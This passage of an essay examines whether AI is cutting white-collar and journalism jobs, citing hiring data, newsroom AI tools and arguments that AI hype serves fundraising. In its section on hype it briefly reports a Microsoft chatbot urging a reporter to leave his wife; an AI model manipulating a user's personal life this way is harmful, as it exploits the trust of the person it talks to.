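Employment figures can show whether jobs are disappearing, but not easily why. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to "1m+ missing jobs" (Axios, November 2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the researchers offered AI only as a possible cause.

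Their caution is sensible, because the larger figure assumes that the old trend would have continued, and employers also had other reasons to hire less, including higher interest rates and the pandemic hiring sprees. The computer scientist Cal Newport complains of "vibe reporting", in which journalists put AI and job losses side by side and let readers infer the connection. His example is a Quartz article on Amazon's decision to lay off 16,000 workers. Still, slow hiring is roughly what one would expect if AI were replacing people gradually, because it's easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. The effect on freelancers is even harder to see in the figures, because nobody records a layoff when a copywriter loses a client.

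The best recent evidence on AI use in journalism is an October 2025 audit of US newspapers, cited in The Objective's *It’s healthy for student journalists to raise concerns about AI* (2026). It found that articles written partly or wholly by AI had become increasingly common since ChatGPT's release, especially in smaller local outlets. This is consistent with a financial motive, since small papers tend to have little money. But the audit can't show how many jobs have been lost, because an AI-written article may replace a reporter's work or cover something that nobody would otherwise have covered.

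Newspapers that use AI usually say it frees journalists for better work. The Cleveland Plain Dealer uses a language model to turn reporters' material into drafts, which editors and reporters then check. Its editor says this gives reporters an extra workday each week. The newsletter writer brokenbottleboy, in *AI;DR*, doesn't believe that people control every step. In this view, a reporter works out what the facts mean while writing, so whoever or whatever produces the draft has already shaped the story. The worry is fair, but reporters have long phoned in facts for someone else to write up.

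McClatchy, a newspaper chain, uses a tool that rewrites its journalists' stories for different audiences. According to CJR, the company tells staff that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". The Sacramento Bee then used it to produce an article about sexual assault allegations, and the article contained an error. Errors are especially serious in this kind of article because they can lead to a lawsuit.

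Journalists no longer agree about AI. *Media's civil war over AI*, from embedded, describes a Fortune editor, Nick Lichtenberg, who uses AI to help write seven stories a day, and a New York Times book reviewer, Alex Preston, who lost that work after using an AI tool. Lichtenberg's output is a clear example of Read's point about automation. He keeps his job, but other journalists might otherwise have written some of those stories.

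### Selling the future of work

AI companies have a reason to talk about replacing workers, because the promise attracts money. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined how ChatGPT came to cause so much excitement, using the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent people and 86 New York Times articles. Companies presented the chatbots as sources of knowledge, and OpenAI invited users to "Ask me anything!" Journalists dwelt on eerie behaviour, such as the Microsoft chatbot that urged the Times reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife, and covered the rivalry between companies as a battle. Open letters about human extinction then drew even more attention to the technology.

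The study's most useful finding is that the companies didn't create the hype alone. The Times used the language of battle more than the executives did, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that talk of a "race" sometimes concerned him. Bareis argues that hype always needs an audience to spread it and that somebody always profits. The study has no figures on investment, so it can't show how much money the hype raised or for whom.

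Bareis defines hype partly by exaggerated and implausible promises, so someone has to check which promises are plausible. Yet Bareis advises critics to ignore the people behind the hype or challenge their authority to speak, because arguing over the evidence gives them more attention. This advice may reduce their publicity, but it won't help anyone find out which promises are true.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made the link with money more directly. According to MIT News, he told Salon's Russell Payne that talk of artificial superintelligence gives AI companies a boost, "especially in terms of being able to raise funding". He told Fortune (2026) that truly huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", or artificial general intelligence. A company whose valuation depends on such gains therefore has to persuade investors that AGI is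 coming. Kiplinger's *AI Start-ups Keep Scoring Huge Sums* suggests that some investors are already thinking about AGI instead of the return on their investment.

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and technology activist, extends this argument to big established companies in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, an interview from June 2026. A share is a claim on future earnings, so investors pay more for a company they expect to grow. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company earning $1 billion a year is worth $40 billion while investors expect growth and $15 billion once they stop. A convincing story about a new market is worth $25 billion to its shareholders before the market exists. Executives who are paid in shares benefit directly, and the company can use its expensive shares to buy other firms. Doctorow thinks this is why technology companies keep producing bubbles,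 and that the promise to replace labour has made AI the biggest one yet. He put the AI bubble at $1.4 trillion, double the figure of a year before.

Doctorow argues that AI can replace workers even if it can't do their jobs, because a salesman only has to convince a boss who already wants a workplace without workers. He calls a person assisted by a machine a "centaur" and a person who serves one a "reverse centaur". The second term is a fair description of Miller's role in his last months with his team.

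The example of the $40 article suggests a simpler motive, since the publisher knows the machine is worse and profits anyway. The boss Doctorow describes has made a mistake and will suffer when the machine can't do the work. The difference matters to workers because the mistaken boss may hire people back, while the publisher has no reason to. CNET's pause looks more like the boss's mistake, and the copywriter's client looks more like the publisher. Salon's introduction to the interview mentions a "tsunami of layoffs", but the Burning Glass researchers found mostly reduced hiring, which suggests a slower change than either case.

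Doctorow also thinks critics help the companies when they treat AI as extraordinary, even extraordinarily dangerous. Others have argued similarly about warnings of disaster. The novelist Stephen Marche, quoted in Dawn, wrote that Silicon Valley uses "apocalypse for marketing purposes". James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, observed in the magazine Noema that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are the people building it, as Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* recounts.

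These writers may well be right about the motive, but a claim can be true even if it benefits the person making it. Anthropic benefits from announcing that its model did 41.3% of a set of freelance projects as well as a professional would, but the result is still strong evidence of what the model can do.

A company has a reason to tell investors that AI will replace workers, even while assuring its employees that it won't. BuzzFeed's shares doubled on its AI plans while Peretti was telling staff not to expect cuts. Anyone who dismisses every self-serving statement about AI and jobs has to dismiss the reassurances as well as the boasts, and rely on hiring figures instead.
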